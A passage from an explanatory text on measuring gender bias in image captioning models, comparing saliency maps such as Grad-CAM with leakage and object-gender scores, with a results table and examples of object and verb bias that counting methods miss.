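Choosing examples that resemble the new photograph did not solve the problem, because the pool had twice as many men as women and this method mostly selected men. When the researchers kept the examples' captions but replaced the real photographs with generated ones, the gap among captions that name a gender shrank slightly for most models. CLIPScore, a common measure of caption quality, hardly changed in any of these experiments, so a developer who monitors only quality would not notice the change in bias.

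A saliency map over the new photograph does not show how the example pictures and captions in the prompt influence the new caption, because the calculation holds the prompt fixed. To find that influence, a reviewer has to extend the attribution to the examples, or replace them and run the model again.

### Where maps and counts disagree

Maps and counts agree best when the change in the captioner's evidence is large. Nair and colleagues hid progressively more of the people in COCO photographs and used Grad-CAM to measure how much of BLIP's evidence for gender lay outside the person. They compared this with their own score for the influence of objects on gender and with leakage:

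| Part of the person hidden | Grad-CAM share outside the person | Object-to-gender score | Leakage difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 10.0 | 11.3 |
| Part of the outline | 69.8% | 17.3 | 9.0 |
| The whole outline | 72.2% | 28.8 | 10.8 |
| The whole box around the person | 74.8% | 33.4 | 0.1 |

The first two measures rise together, which Nair and colleagues take as support for their score. This support is modest, because any two measures that increase over four steps would agree equally well. The Grad-CAM map is also a poor standard for checking the score, because a quarter of its evidence still falls where the person used to be, even when the whole person is blanked out.

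The measures conflict most clearly on Equalizer. Its maps peak on the person more often than the control's do, and it makes fewer gender errors, but its captions leak more gender information. All three results can be true because they concern different words. The pointing game tests the map for "woman", a word the leakage test removes before it starts. Hirota and colleagues criticize the pointing game for ignoring bias in the rest of the sentence.

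Even a large set of saliency maps can miss bias in which objects a captioner mentions. Suppose a captioner mentions the umbrella in most photographs of women with umbrellas but in few photographs of men with them. Each map for "umbrella" would correctly mark an umbrella, and the captions that omit the word would have no map for it. The bias becomes visible only when someone compares captions for similar photographs of men and women.

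The same holds for verbs. Nair and colleagues assembled human-written captions in which men and women appeared equally often with beds, frisbees and umbrellas, but with different verbs. For example, men more often lay on the bed and women more often sat on it. Measures that count gender-object pairs detected no bias, but the two measures that use the whole sentence detected some.

Averages can miss effects that a map would show. If hiding a cake raises the gender score by 0.3 in 25 photographs and lowers it by 0.3 in another 25, the average effect is zero, although the score changed in every photograph. Hide and Seek also gives a score for each photograph, so a reviewer can look for such cases. Tokas and colleagues did not make saliency maps of the same photographs. Doing so would test the maps directly, because a contrastive map for "man" minus "woman" ought to mark the cake more strongly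 in the photographs where hiding it changes the balance between those two words.
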